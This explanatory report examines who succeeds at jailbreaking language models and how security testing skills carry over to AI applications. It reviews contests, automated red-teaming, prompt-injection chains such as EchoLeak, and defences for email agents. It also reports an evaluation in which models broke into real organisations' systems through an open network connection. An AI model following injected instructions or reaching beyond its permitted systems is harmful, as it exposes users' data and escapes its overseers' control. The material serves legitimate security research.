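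Ordinary language explains why so many people could try to jailbreak models, but not why they succeeded. The 39 novices who asked directly for a fake news story wrote clear English, and the model refused them all. Fluency probably helps more after a refusal, because any fluent speaker can rephrase a request in many ways, some of which will look unlike the examples that taught the model to refuse. Inie and colleagues sorted their participants' methods into 12 strategies. Most involve persuasion, fiction, imaginary settings or choice of tone, but others use techniques a novelist would be unlikely to think of, such as program code, encoded text or oddities in how models split text into tokens.

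Jailbreakers can also tell immediately whether they have succeeded. Someone who asks for a fake news story only has to read the reply, whereas a tester of the expenses program has to know the company's rule to recognise an improper approval. Even a partial answer helps, because it suggests which part of the request to change.

This works less well for other goals. A person who gets a chatbot to explain how to open a particular lock may not know whether the explanation is right. Success can also be hard to judge for technical reasons. Some of Inie and colleagues' participants tried to make an application reveal instructions that its developer had hidden, but an outsider can't easily tell real instructions from invented ones. A few built their own version, which takes some programming, and checked the model's answer against hidden instructions they had written themselves.

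A third explanation is that trying takes little time and failing has almost no penalty. Yu and colleagues' participants wrote at least 766 prompts that failed, or more than eight per person, and lost only a little time by doing so. Most of the hobbyists in the interviews spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. If each try independently has a 7% chance of success, as with the burglary scene, the chance of at least one success is 52% after ten tries and 89% after thirty. Someone with no particular talent could therefore do quite well by persisting.

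Yu and colleagues built a program in which one language model reworded a failed jailbreak prompt and another rated the harm in the reply, repeating this up to 100 times. It turned 729 of 766 failed prompts into successful ones. The other 37 were simple requests of one or two sentences. The researchers had told the program what kinds of change to make, based on their study of successful jailbreaks, so persistence alone doesn't explain the result. But it shows how far a person could get with a few general ideas and a lot of patience.

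Penetration testers can also make attempts with little effort, often using automated tools to make thousands. But repeating a failed request can work against a chatbot because its replies vary, while doing so against the expenses server is pointless.

Working examples also spread quickly. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, someone using the name Pliny the Prompter posted a working jailbreak for GPT-4o about four hours after OpenAI introduced the model on May 13, 2024. Until OpenAI blocked it, anyone could copy it and use it. Some jailbreaks also work on more than one model. Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreaks from public websites and forums and tried them on three models with a wide range of forbidden requests. Four of the jailbreaks succeeded more than half the time on average.

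A single inventive person can therefore make thousands of others look skilled, because copying a prompt takes no understanding of it. This makes it difficult to draw conclusions from the number of people who can jailbreak a model. But copying can't explain every success, since participants in the experiment received no examples and couldn't confer, and novices still succeeded with excuses they made up themselves. Some may have seen jailbreaks online beforehand, but 33 of the 92 participants said afterwards that they were astonished a seemingly secure model could be manipulated like this, so the idea was evidently new to many of them.

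The last explanation is that other kinds of knowledge can matter more than knowledge of computers. People who are good at persuading others, including security testers who have practiced social engineering, might also be good at persuading models. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes Wharton business school research suggesting that models may be vulnerable to many of the tactics that influence people. The novices' protective excuses fit this idea, since people have long appealed to someone's safety to get others to bend a rule.

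This explanation is plausible but has the weakest support. A tactic can work on a model even if the person using it isn't persuasive, and neither Inie and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues measured whether persuasive people did better. Subject knowledge is also untested here, because writing fake news requires none. It probably matters more in a field like chemistry, where an attacker needs to know what to ask for and whether the answer is correct.

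### Who counts as a non-expert?

Of the 28 participants in Inie and colleagues' study, eight had a doctorate and another six had a master's or other graduate degree. Two gave high school as their highest level of education, one had dropped out of community college and one was self-taught. Inie and colleagues describe the participants as expert users.

People without security training can therefore still have relevant skills. A machine-learning researcher who has never done a penetration test still knows how a model builds its reply and what its training data looked like, which is platform knowledge. If that researcher jailbreaks a chatbot, the success shows only that one kind of technical expertise can replace another. A success by the inventory worker would be better evidence that the task needs no technical background, but the paper doesn't link individual results to jobs, and people with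 nontechnical jobs may have technical hobbies.

The "novices" in the experiment may have had security training. Inie and colleagues say Yu and colleagues found that people without "specific computational training" could jailbreak models. But Yu and colleagues' screening questions covered only gender, age and self-rated knowledge of jailbreaking, and their paper doesn't report anyone's job or security training. A penetration tester who had never attacked a chatbot could have rated themselves 2 out of 10 and been counted as a novice, while a teenager who had spent months on jailbreaking forums could have been counted as an expert.

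The experiment shows that knowing about jailbreaks probably helps people jailbreak models, but it doesn't show whether security training does. Researchers could test this by comparing penetration testers with people from other professions, all new to jailbreaking and with similar experience of chatbots. They would need several kinds of task, since a tester's habits might help with extracting hidden instructions but not with obtaining a fake news story.

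Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, opened a public jailbreaking contest site called the Arena in September 2024. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. This case suggests that people from other professions can excel at jailbreaking, but it doesn't show that a lawyer's practice with wording and argument helps. Thousands of people took part, and any winner's profession could have seemed to explain the result in hindsight.

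Pliny is harder to classify. Latent Space's December 2025 interview *Jailbreaking AGI* presents Pliny as a leader of BT6, a collective of 28 "white-hat" hackers, meaning people who attack systems to make them safer. Pliny remains anonymous and spoke with a disguised voice, so outsiders can't easily check what training Pliny had before jailbreaking chatbots. By the time of the interview, any earlier training may not have mattered much, because someone who has attacked models for years and works with a team of hackers is already an expert.

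The early hobbyists were already moving toward professional work. One told Inie and colleagues that they wanted "somebody to hire me to do this", and the interviewees' job titles included staff prompt engineer. As the best "untrained" jailbreakers turn professional, studies of them become harder to interpret, because those who remain amateurs no longer represent everyone who started as one.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking AI agents takes significantly more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did. An attacker may have to plant text on a web page where an agent will come across it during a task, which takes more work to test than typing into a chat window. Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to do such work. Even so, he thought an undergraduate from a non-technical field could probably become "pretty competent" without years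 of experience. Gray Swan depends on a supply of new red teamers, so he has a reason to be encouraging.

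## Who succeeds when many people and automated tools attack the same models?

Contests in which hundreds of people attack the same models are better evidence of which backgrounds help than a single result, such as a lawyer once topping a jailbreaking contest. In these contests, a small minority of participants usually find most of the failures. But none of the contests below reports how many participants worked in security, so the results can't show whether security training explains who does well.

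### What the contests asked people to do

HackAPrompt and the DEF CON exercise had made public contests of this kind familiar by 2023. Several organisers have since published detailed results.

Crucible is a free website with challenges built around AI systems, such as getting a model to reveal protected information. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of attempts on 30 of these challenges. The security conference Black Hat used Crucible for an official event in 2024, so Crucible's users probably include many security people.

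Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests of filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. Anthropic first offered invited jailbreakers up to $15,000 for a method that worked on ten questions. It then let the public attack an improved version of the filters online for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons.

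*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Participants attacked 22 models working as agents with simulated tools. In one scenario, they had to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a harder contest that Gray Swan ran in late 2025. Attackers hid instructions in material that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

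| Contest | Participants | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible, February 2024 to March 2025 | 1,674 | 214,271 attempts | 4,214 successes (2.0%) |
| Bounty on Anthropic's filters, over two months | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public test of Anthropic's filters, February 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours | Four answered all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
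| Agent contest, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 successes (3.4%) |
| Hidden-instruction contest, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 successes (3.2%) |

The three percentages are similar mostly by coincidence, because each average depends on which targets the organisers chose, where people spent their time and what counts as a try. On Crucible, the success rate ranged from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest, which also attracted a quarter of all attempts. In the spring 2025 agent contest, counting successes per session instead of per attempt raises the rate from 3.4% to 12.7%.

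Anthropic's total of 339 participants in the public test seems to leave out anyone who failed the first question, because its chart shows the same number passing that question. The true share who passed all eight questions was therefore probably below 1.2%.

### A few people find most of the failures

In the hidden-instruction contest, the top 50 people, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the attempts and 88% of the successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts, compared with about 80 for everyone else.

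If the same 50 people made the most attempts and had the most successes, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and found more failures mainly because they kept trying. But Dziemian and colleagues may have ranked people separately on each measure, and the most persistent people may also have chosen harder targets. Persistence did help, since successes on each model rose roughly in step with attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that people were running out of failures to find.

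Skill is easier to see in attacks that work across many scenarios and models. One participant's template, with small changes, succeeded 63 times, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other participants each had their own template and made all the successful attacks that used it. Most of the 464 participants did not invent such a template, though anyone could have copied one afterwards.

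Crucible's figures are just as lopsided. The typical user made 18 attempts in total, while one user made 37,698, nearly 18% of all attempts. About 41% of users never solved a challenge. But people who took on a challenge eventually solved it 49% of the time, though only 2% of individual attempts worked.

Success against weak models also poorly predicted success against strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. The results of a study of who is good at jailbreaking could therefore depend on which models it used.

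### Did security professionals do better?

None of these studies can answer this question. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls its participants "expert red-teamers" but gives no breakdown by profession in its description of the contest. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* calls the people in Anthropic's public test researchers and also refers to the wider security and AI research community. HackerOne's business is running bug bounties, so it has a reason to credit that community. Anthropic names the winners but doesn't give their professions.

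Organisers could easily ask entrants their occupation at sign-up. This would help show who succeeds but wouldn't settle the question, because entrants choose what to attack and for how long. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a contest with over 500 participants that shows how much these choices can matter. In one scenario, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against a Gemini model with no added defence, and 43.7% succeeded after the researchers added one. The defence may have made the model easier to attack, but different people may have attacked the two versions, or people may have practised on one before trying the other.

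Prizes also influence the results. Nasr and colleagues paid extra for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, while the agent contest rewarded speed and the total number of successes. A careful auditor trying to understand one serious failure might have done badly under either scheme.

A fairer study would recruit penetration testers and people from other fields who have similar experience with chatbots, and record their backgrounds in detail. It would randomly assign each person either a model alone or an application built around the same model, such as an assistant that handles expense claims. Everyone would get ten paid hours and the same AI tools, so that no group could win by having more free time or better software. Judges who didn't know the participants' backgrounds would count the distinct, serious failures.

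Suppose 50% of penetration testers and 30% of the others find a serious failure in the model alone. The study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A study would be more informative if it tested whether the professionals' lead depends on the target. If penetration testers led by 30 percentage points on the application but only 10 on the model alone, their advantage would come largely from knowing about the software around the model. Detecting that 20-point difference takes about twice as many people per group, or 720 across the four groups, which is more than entered the whole hidden-instruction contest.

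Gray Swan may be able to attract that many. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the hidden-instruction contest now recurs, with rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. There is also a three-week bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Kahn reports $300,000 in prizes for the relaunched Arena. That would pay 720 people about $42 an hour for ten hours each, which might be enough for a student but would not tempt many experienced penetration testers.

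### How much harder jailbreaking has become

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how long its own experts take to jailbreak leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records a 40-fold difference in the effort needed for two models released six months apart. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gives the two times as ten minutes and seven hours.

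Those two models show how much a developer can improve, but they aren't an average for the industry. Davies also reports that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took about ten minutes. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the institute's experts needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and five hours for others. They got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

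Davies attributes the gains to companies' deliberate work on a subset of dangerous requests. Greater capability alone did not make models much more resistant. In the institute's data, capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The figure was almost the same in the hidden-instruction contest, although with only 13 models the relationship was not statistically significant.

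Two tests published in July 2026 seem to disagree about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (Forlini and Kahn, 2026) reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. The research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 resisted the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300.

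Access may explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI had given the institute privileged access to the system, which probably sped up the work and isn't available to ordinary users. A result of "held" therefore applies only to the budget and level of access used in the test, and to the date of the test. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's protections against cyber misuse within days of its release in June, before FAR.AI published its results.

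More recent figures suggest that the gap between companies remains. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons. In reports dated November 2026, the estimates were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try more than once, but a company that monitors its service may soon block their account.

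Almost anyone may still be able to jailbreak the less protected models, or get much ordinary harmful content from the others, but this isn't true of the requests that companies guard most carefully. Participants in Anthropic's public test spent an average of about 11 hours each, and nearly all of them failed to get through the eight questions. An automatic grader also told them whether each answer was detailed enough, an advantage that real attackers lack. A real attacker would have to find out by following the answers, which is slower and much more dangerous.

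These are all times to find a jailbreak, not to copy one. As jailbreaks get harder to find, fewer people can discover an attack on a well-defended model, but the number who could use it once it becomes public falls less. Anthropic has responded by paying for private reports. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* records a move to an invite-only bounty in May 2025, and one aim of its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is now to give people one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

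### People against automated attackers

By 2025, expert humans were still routinely beating automated methods at attacking language models. Many machine-learning researchers had expected language models to be like image classifiers, where simple algorithms found the tiny alterations that fool a model far better than any person could. Security researchers have had the opposite experience with automation. As Nasr and colleagues explain, people attacking ordinary computer systems use plenty of tools, but new attacks have mostly depended on human ingenuity.

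Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on 29 scenarios. The search used a language model to write attacks, then kept and improved the promising ones, with up to 800 queries per scenario. It succeeded in 69% of the scenarios. In each of the 29, at least one person succeeded.

The collective score is high largely because so many people took part. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of breaking a system, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. The automated search ran only once on each scenario, and the researchers expect that several runs would have done better.

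Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios, so their results can be compared more closely with those of the automated search. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, about two more than the search, and the other two did worse than it did. Even these three could spend more effort on some scenarios than on others. At best, the result suggests that in 2025 a good automated attacker was roughly as effective as a dedicated contestant.

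On Crucible, automation seems to have been far more successful than manual work. People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The rate was 76.9% for those who relied on automation alone and 63.1% for those who combined the two. People used automation in only about 5% of the cases where they took on a challenge.

But users chose their own methods. Someone who can write a program to attack a model probably has more technical skill than the average user, and might also have done better by hand. Mulla and colleagues also sorted sessions partly by size, labelling those with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with over 1,000 as automated. Anyone who gave up on a puzzle after five requests would therefore have lowered the manual success rate. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, and describe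 automation as an untapped opportunity. A fair test would randomly assign people to work with or without automation.

Their breakdown by type of challenge is more useful. Automation did best on challenges that required searching systematically through many variations or matching a pattern. People sometimes did better when a challenge needed an unusual idea, and they solved some of these about five times faster. An auditor who runs a scanner while working out who should be allowed to approve an expense claim divides the work in a similar way.

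People and tools also find different kinds of failure, as they do in ordinary software. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss effective inputs that are unlike anything a person would write, but programs with access to a model's weights can find them. Automated methods had not found some human strategies that worked on many models. The paper also cites a finding that the most capable AI attackers were already about as good as experienced human red teamers.

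Automated attackers have improved since 2025. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. A 2025 comparison in which people did better than automated tools is therefore weak evidence about which will do better at the end of 2026.

People still have to decide what the automated attacker should aim for and whether it succeeded. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking program learned to raise its score by exploiting a known quirk of language models, which taught the researchers nothing useful about the defence. They noticed because they checked the attacks by hand. In the 2025 agent contest, an AI system judged submissions quickly, and experts from the British and American institutes handled appeals when its verdict was in doubt. An auditor's habit of asking whether a scanner's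 alert is a real flaw should be useful for this kind of checking.

Contests also supply new attacks for automated tests. Gray Swan uses attacks from its public contests in its benchmarks, much as OpenAI did with some of its outside testers' findings.

### AI systems that do security research

AI models now do expert work in security. In 2025, the UK institute tested the first model to complete cyber tasks that typically need more than ten years of human experience, according to its trends report. By mid-2026, models were producing new research. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, with usage costs of about $100,000. The attack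 effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a case study in which its engineers used leading models to audit their own research platform for unsafe settings. The engineers were in a good position to judge the models' findings because they knew what the platform was for and which settings they had intended.

AI agents do less well when they have to infer a system's design from outside. BB Arena gives agents 100 web applications and similar targets to attack, without source code or hints. To solve one, an agent has to prove a whole chain of flaws. In the November 2026 results, the best of 31 configurations solved 22. The company behind the benchmark sells practice targets for training AI, so it benefits if current models appear to need practice. Still, HAWK's designers had published exactly how their scheme worked, whereas BB Arena's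 agents had to discover the rules. The two tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to design knowledge alone.

AI tools make a tester's background harder to interpret. Someone with no security training can now ask a model to explain a web protocol or suggest flaws to look for, which used to take years of experience with platforms and their common flaws. But they may not be able to judge the model's suggestions. A contest that records people's professions but not the AI tools they use could attribute results to a contestant's skill when they came from the tool.

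## Which security skills carry over when a model is part of a larger application?

Once a company builds a model into a product, testers again have a design to work from. For an email assistant, programmers decided which mailboxes it can search, which commands it can send to the mail server and how the application displays its replies. These decisions may be documented, and a patient tester can discover many of those that aren't. No document explains why the model follows one hidden instruction and ignores another, but testers can often work without that explanation by assuming the model will follow any hidden instruction.

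Bullwinkel and colleagues write that testers must assume a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, including any private information in its input. An auditor can read the application's code and permissions to work out what a stranger could do after fooling an AI assistant with an email, though how often such emails would fool it is a statistical question.

### Mapping an email assistant

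*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that can search a user's email and calendar and send, move, or delete messages. The paper treats the user as an unlikely attacker, because the assistant can do only what the user can already do. The likely attacker is an outsider who sends the user an email or a calendar invitation. This attacker might want to steal information, send messages in the user's name (perhaps asking a colleague to ignore a security alert), or hide something by deleting an urgent message.

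A security tester could have written this threat model without knowing anything about language models. The tester could then find the trust boundaries by following one email from a stranger through the system:

| Boundary | Less trusted side | More trusted side | What a tester would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Anyone who knows the user's address | The mailbox | Does the spam filter react to plain text with no malware attached? |
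| Retrieval | The stranger's email | The model's input, next to the user's request and private messages | Which requests make the assistant fetch email from outside? |
| Action | The model's output | The mail server, which acts with the user's permissions | Which commands does the server accept, and does anything check where they came from? |
| Display | The model's output | The user's screen and browser | Can a reply make the browser contact an outside website? |

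Retrieval matters most because it takes the stranger's text from a list of messages and puts it in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. In the worst case, the text can then influence everything the model can do, including searching any message the assistant has access to, running any command the server accepts and opening any website the browser will load. Someone with the design documents could list all of these in an afternoon, while an outsider would have to find them by experiment.

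Some of the assistant's features are riskier than others. A request to list tomorrow's meetings exposes little if the assistant only displays them. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants, based on the user's recent messages. A tester with time to attack only one feature should probably choose this one, because it combines a stranger's text, the user's private messages and an outgoing reply.

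### The confused deputy

Unlike the expenses program, which lacked a check on the manager's team, the email assistant can fail even when every check is present. For example, a hidden line in an email could make the assistant send a confidential contract to a stranger. The mail server checks whether the user may read the contract and whether the user may send email. Both are allowed, so the server sends the contract, although the user never asked for that.

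Security professionals call this a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority for someone who has less. It also happens in ordinary software. For example, an office print service might be able to read every file in the company and print any file an employee names. An employee who isn't allowed to open the salary list could ask the service to print it. A programmer can fix this by making the service check the employee's permissions first, which works because the service can identify who sent the request.

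The email assistant can identify the logged-in user, but it can't reliably determine whether the model's command resulted from the user's words, the stranger's words or both. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. He argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from one that contains a language model.

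### What testers found, and how

Microsoft's video-processing application, mentioned earlier, contained an ordinary confused deputy. The company's red team scanned the application's backend services and found an outdated component with a known weakness. They could send it a specially made video file to make the server send requests inside Microsoft's network that an outsider couldn't send directly. Microsoft updated the component and isolated it from the network. The product used generative AI, but the model played no part in the attack, and a web security tester could have found the flaw with existing skills.

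*Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), a talk by Microsoft's red team at the BlueHat India conference, still gave traditional security failures "top billing" over prompt injection, according to its abstract. One example was credentials left in the source code of a Copilot product, the kind of mistake a code audit finds. Another was a simple jailbreak that could delete tables from a live database because Copilot was connected to it. The jailbreak needed some skill with prompts, but an auditor could have asked beforehand why the assistant had permission to delete anything.

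Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite outside researchers who found that an eavesdropper could work out the token lengths in an encrypted chatbot reply without decrypting it, then use them to reconstruct much of the text. Finding this took platform knowledge about both encrypted traffic and how chatbots send text. The remedy was to transmit replies more safely, without changing the model.

In another Microsoft operation, testers attacked the model and the software together. They first used prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of the application's internal functions. They then planted instructions in material the model would read, which led it to write a script using those functions. When the script ran, it extracted private user data. Mapping a system and then exploiting it would be familiar to a penetration tester, but these testers did the mapping in a new way.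 They could learn about the application by prompting it, which partly replaced the design documents they might otherwise have needed.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, came close to the worst case for the email assistant. Copilot can search an employee's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered that an outsider could steal information through it just by sending the employee an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs what happened from published accounts. The email looked like ordinary business text but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to fetch the email, Copilot put confidential information into its reply in a form that made the employee's software send it to the attacker, without the employee having to click on anything.

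The attack got past three Microsoft defences. One filter looked for injected instructions, but the attackers had phrased theirs as a message to a person. Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies but missed a less common link format. The third defence, a browser rule, allowed contact only with approved sites, but an approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request. That service was a second confused deputy, and it did not involve a language model.

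Finding this chain took skill with prompts as well as web security experience. Getting past the first filter depended mostly on wording, while the other steps drew on knowledge of how filters miss unusual formats and how trusted services can act as relays. Someone who knew only how to jailbreak models might have got Copilot to show the employee a secret that the employee could already read, while a web tester with no experience of prompts would have found a relay but couldn't have got Copilot to send data through it.

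EchoLeak also shows why an auditor should examine all four boundaries. The information leaked when the employee's screen displayed Copilot's reply. Someone who checked only Copilot's commands might have concluded that it couldn't leak anything, because it couldn't send email by itself.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection used to extract data from an AI product in real use. But it was researchers who used it, and they reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that any attacker had exploited it.

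In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), early access helped the testers learn the system's architecture. They then found two new software vulnerabilities. At first they thought other protections in the product would stop attackers from using either one.

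They changed their minds after combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent through its input. The combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The speed suggests that OpenAI changed ordinary software rather than retraining the model, though OpenAI doesn't say.

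Conventional severity ratings could have misled the testers here. A penetration tester who finds a flaw behind a solid barrier may reasonably rate the flaw as minor. But a barrier that depends on a model behaving properly will sometimes fail, and an attacker can keep trying. CAISI's team included experts in both cybersecurity and AI agent security, which probably helped them reconsider the severity.

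Attackers can also target the systems a developer uses to build its product instead of the product itself. In May 2026, VentureBeat examined four such security incidents at three leading AI companies, including one in which a worm compromised two OpenAI employees' devices. VentureBeat argued that AI red teams tested the model but not the systems for building and releasing software. Four incidents can't establish what red teams generally examine, but prompting a model would not have revealed the compromised devices.

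### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the expenses program has a search box and builds each SQL command by pasting in whatever the employee types. Someone who types SQL instead of a colleague's name could make the database list everybody's claims. This is SQL injection, one of the flaws web testers know best.

The standard fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the employee's text, and sends the text separately. The database treats whatever the employee types as a name to look up, never as a command.

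Prompt injection got its name from SQL injection and resembles it on the surface. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to judge whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. As with SQL injection, text that should be data is treated as an instruction. David C reports that many security professionals with web experience assume the two problems are alike, and calls the comparison dangerous.

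A database can handle commands and data separately, so a programmer can use a parameterised query to stop untrusted input from running as a command. A language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, so a developer can't include a stranger's email in a prompt and be sure the model won't treat it as an instruction. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever find a remedy for this as complete as the parameterised query.

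A tester who knows the SQL remedy may therefore mistakenly recommend separating data from instructions as a complete fix. Developers can label an email as outside material or train a model to prioritize its user's instructions, but David C says these measures only make attacks harder. Blocking suspicious phrases is weaker, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Reddy and Gujral agree that developers can't validate ordinary language as strictly as a database field, but they recommend detectors for known injection phrases as one of many layers of defense. Such a detector might stop careless attackers, but EchoLeak's discoverers got past Microsoft's detector with careful wording.

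A parameterised query prevents SQL injection, but even a model that is very resistant to hidden instructions may occasionally follow one. This is still a risk for an assistant that reads email, because an attacker can send the instruction to every employee of a company and needs it to work only once. A web tester who is used to an attack failing every time after a repair might test the assistant a dozen times and wrongly report the problem as fixed.

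Web security experience helps with the earlier parts of the job, when the tester asks where an outsider's text enters the system, which component reads it and what that component is allowed to do. These questions are the same for a search box and an email assistant. The comparison with web applications is misleading mainly about how to fix the flaws.

David C's argument also weakens Bullwinkel and colleagues' hopeful comparison of prompt injections with buffer overflows. David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection because engineers can enforce a separation between data and instructions in both cases. If that is right, the history of buffer overflows still supports using several layers of defence with language models, but it gives little reason to expect similar success.

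SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. Years of breaches led to better tools and habits. David C worries that companies adding generative AI to most of their applications will repeat this pattern.

### Defences that assume the model will fail

If developers can't stop a model from being confused, they can limit the damage with ordinary software that applies the same rule every time. David C advises them to assume that a prompt injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

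David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search the user's mailbox, because the stranger can't.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have a similar principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, its design should make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six general designs that limit agents in this way. For the email assistant, they consider asking the user to confirm actions and two of the more restrictive approaches:

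| Protection | How it works | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The user approves every message, deletion or invitation before it happens | Conceal stolen data in a message that looks normal to the user |
| Fixed plan | The assistant chooses its actions before reading any email or calendar entry | Change the text of a planned message, or who receives it |
| Two models | A model without tools reads outside text, and a model with tools passes the result along without reading it | Tamper with the text that the model without tools produces |

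For example, a user might ask the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Under a fixed plan, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A malicious calendar invitation can't add a third step, such as deleting a message, but it can change the contents of the email.

Stronger protection can make the assistant less useful. If its privileges drop when it reads a stranger's email, it can't search the user's messages for the information the stranger requested. The company has to remove that feature or ask the user to approve each search. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this kind of trade-off. In June 2025, they thought general-purpose agents built on the language models of the time were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they preferred agents limited to particular tasks.

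Auditors can test these defences with familiar methods, without knowing why the model follows a particular instruction. A rule such as "After the assistant reads outside email, it must not send anything without approval" resembles the rule that managers may approve only their own team's claims. An auditor can look for the code that enforces the assistant's rule, list every way for data to leave the application, and try to break the rule through each one. EchoLeak showed that the list must include the browser as well as the send command.

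Someone still has to test the model for the failures that the design allows. With a fixed plan, that includes measuring how often an invitation can alter the boss's email. Defenders can also watch for attacks in progress. David C points out that attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of failed commands from an assistant may be an early warning.

### When the test environment fails

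A test environment is also an application, made up of a model, its tools and the network around them. AI companies measure how well their models can hack by giving them exercises in closed networks, and somebody has to make sure that those networks are closed. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that provided the exercises. Anthropic found the incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The models had used basic techniques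 such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Ordinary security practice could have prevented this. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also never specified in its prompts which systems the models were allowed to attack. Penetration testers list the permitted systems in their written rules of engagement, partly to avoid breaking into a stranger's computer. These skills transfer unchanged because finding an open connection doesn't require understanding the model.

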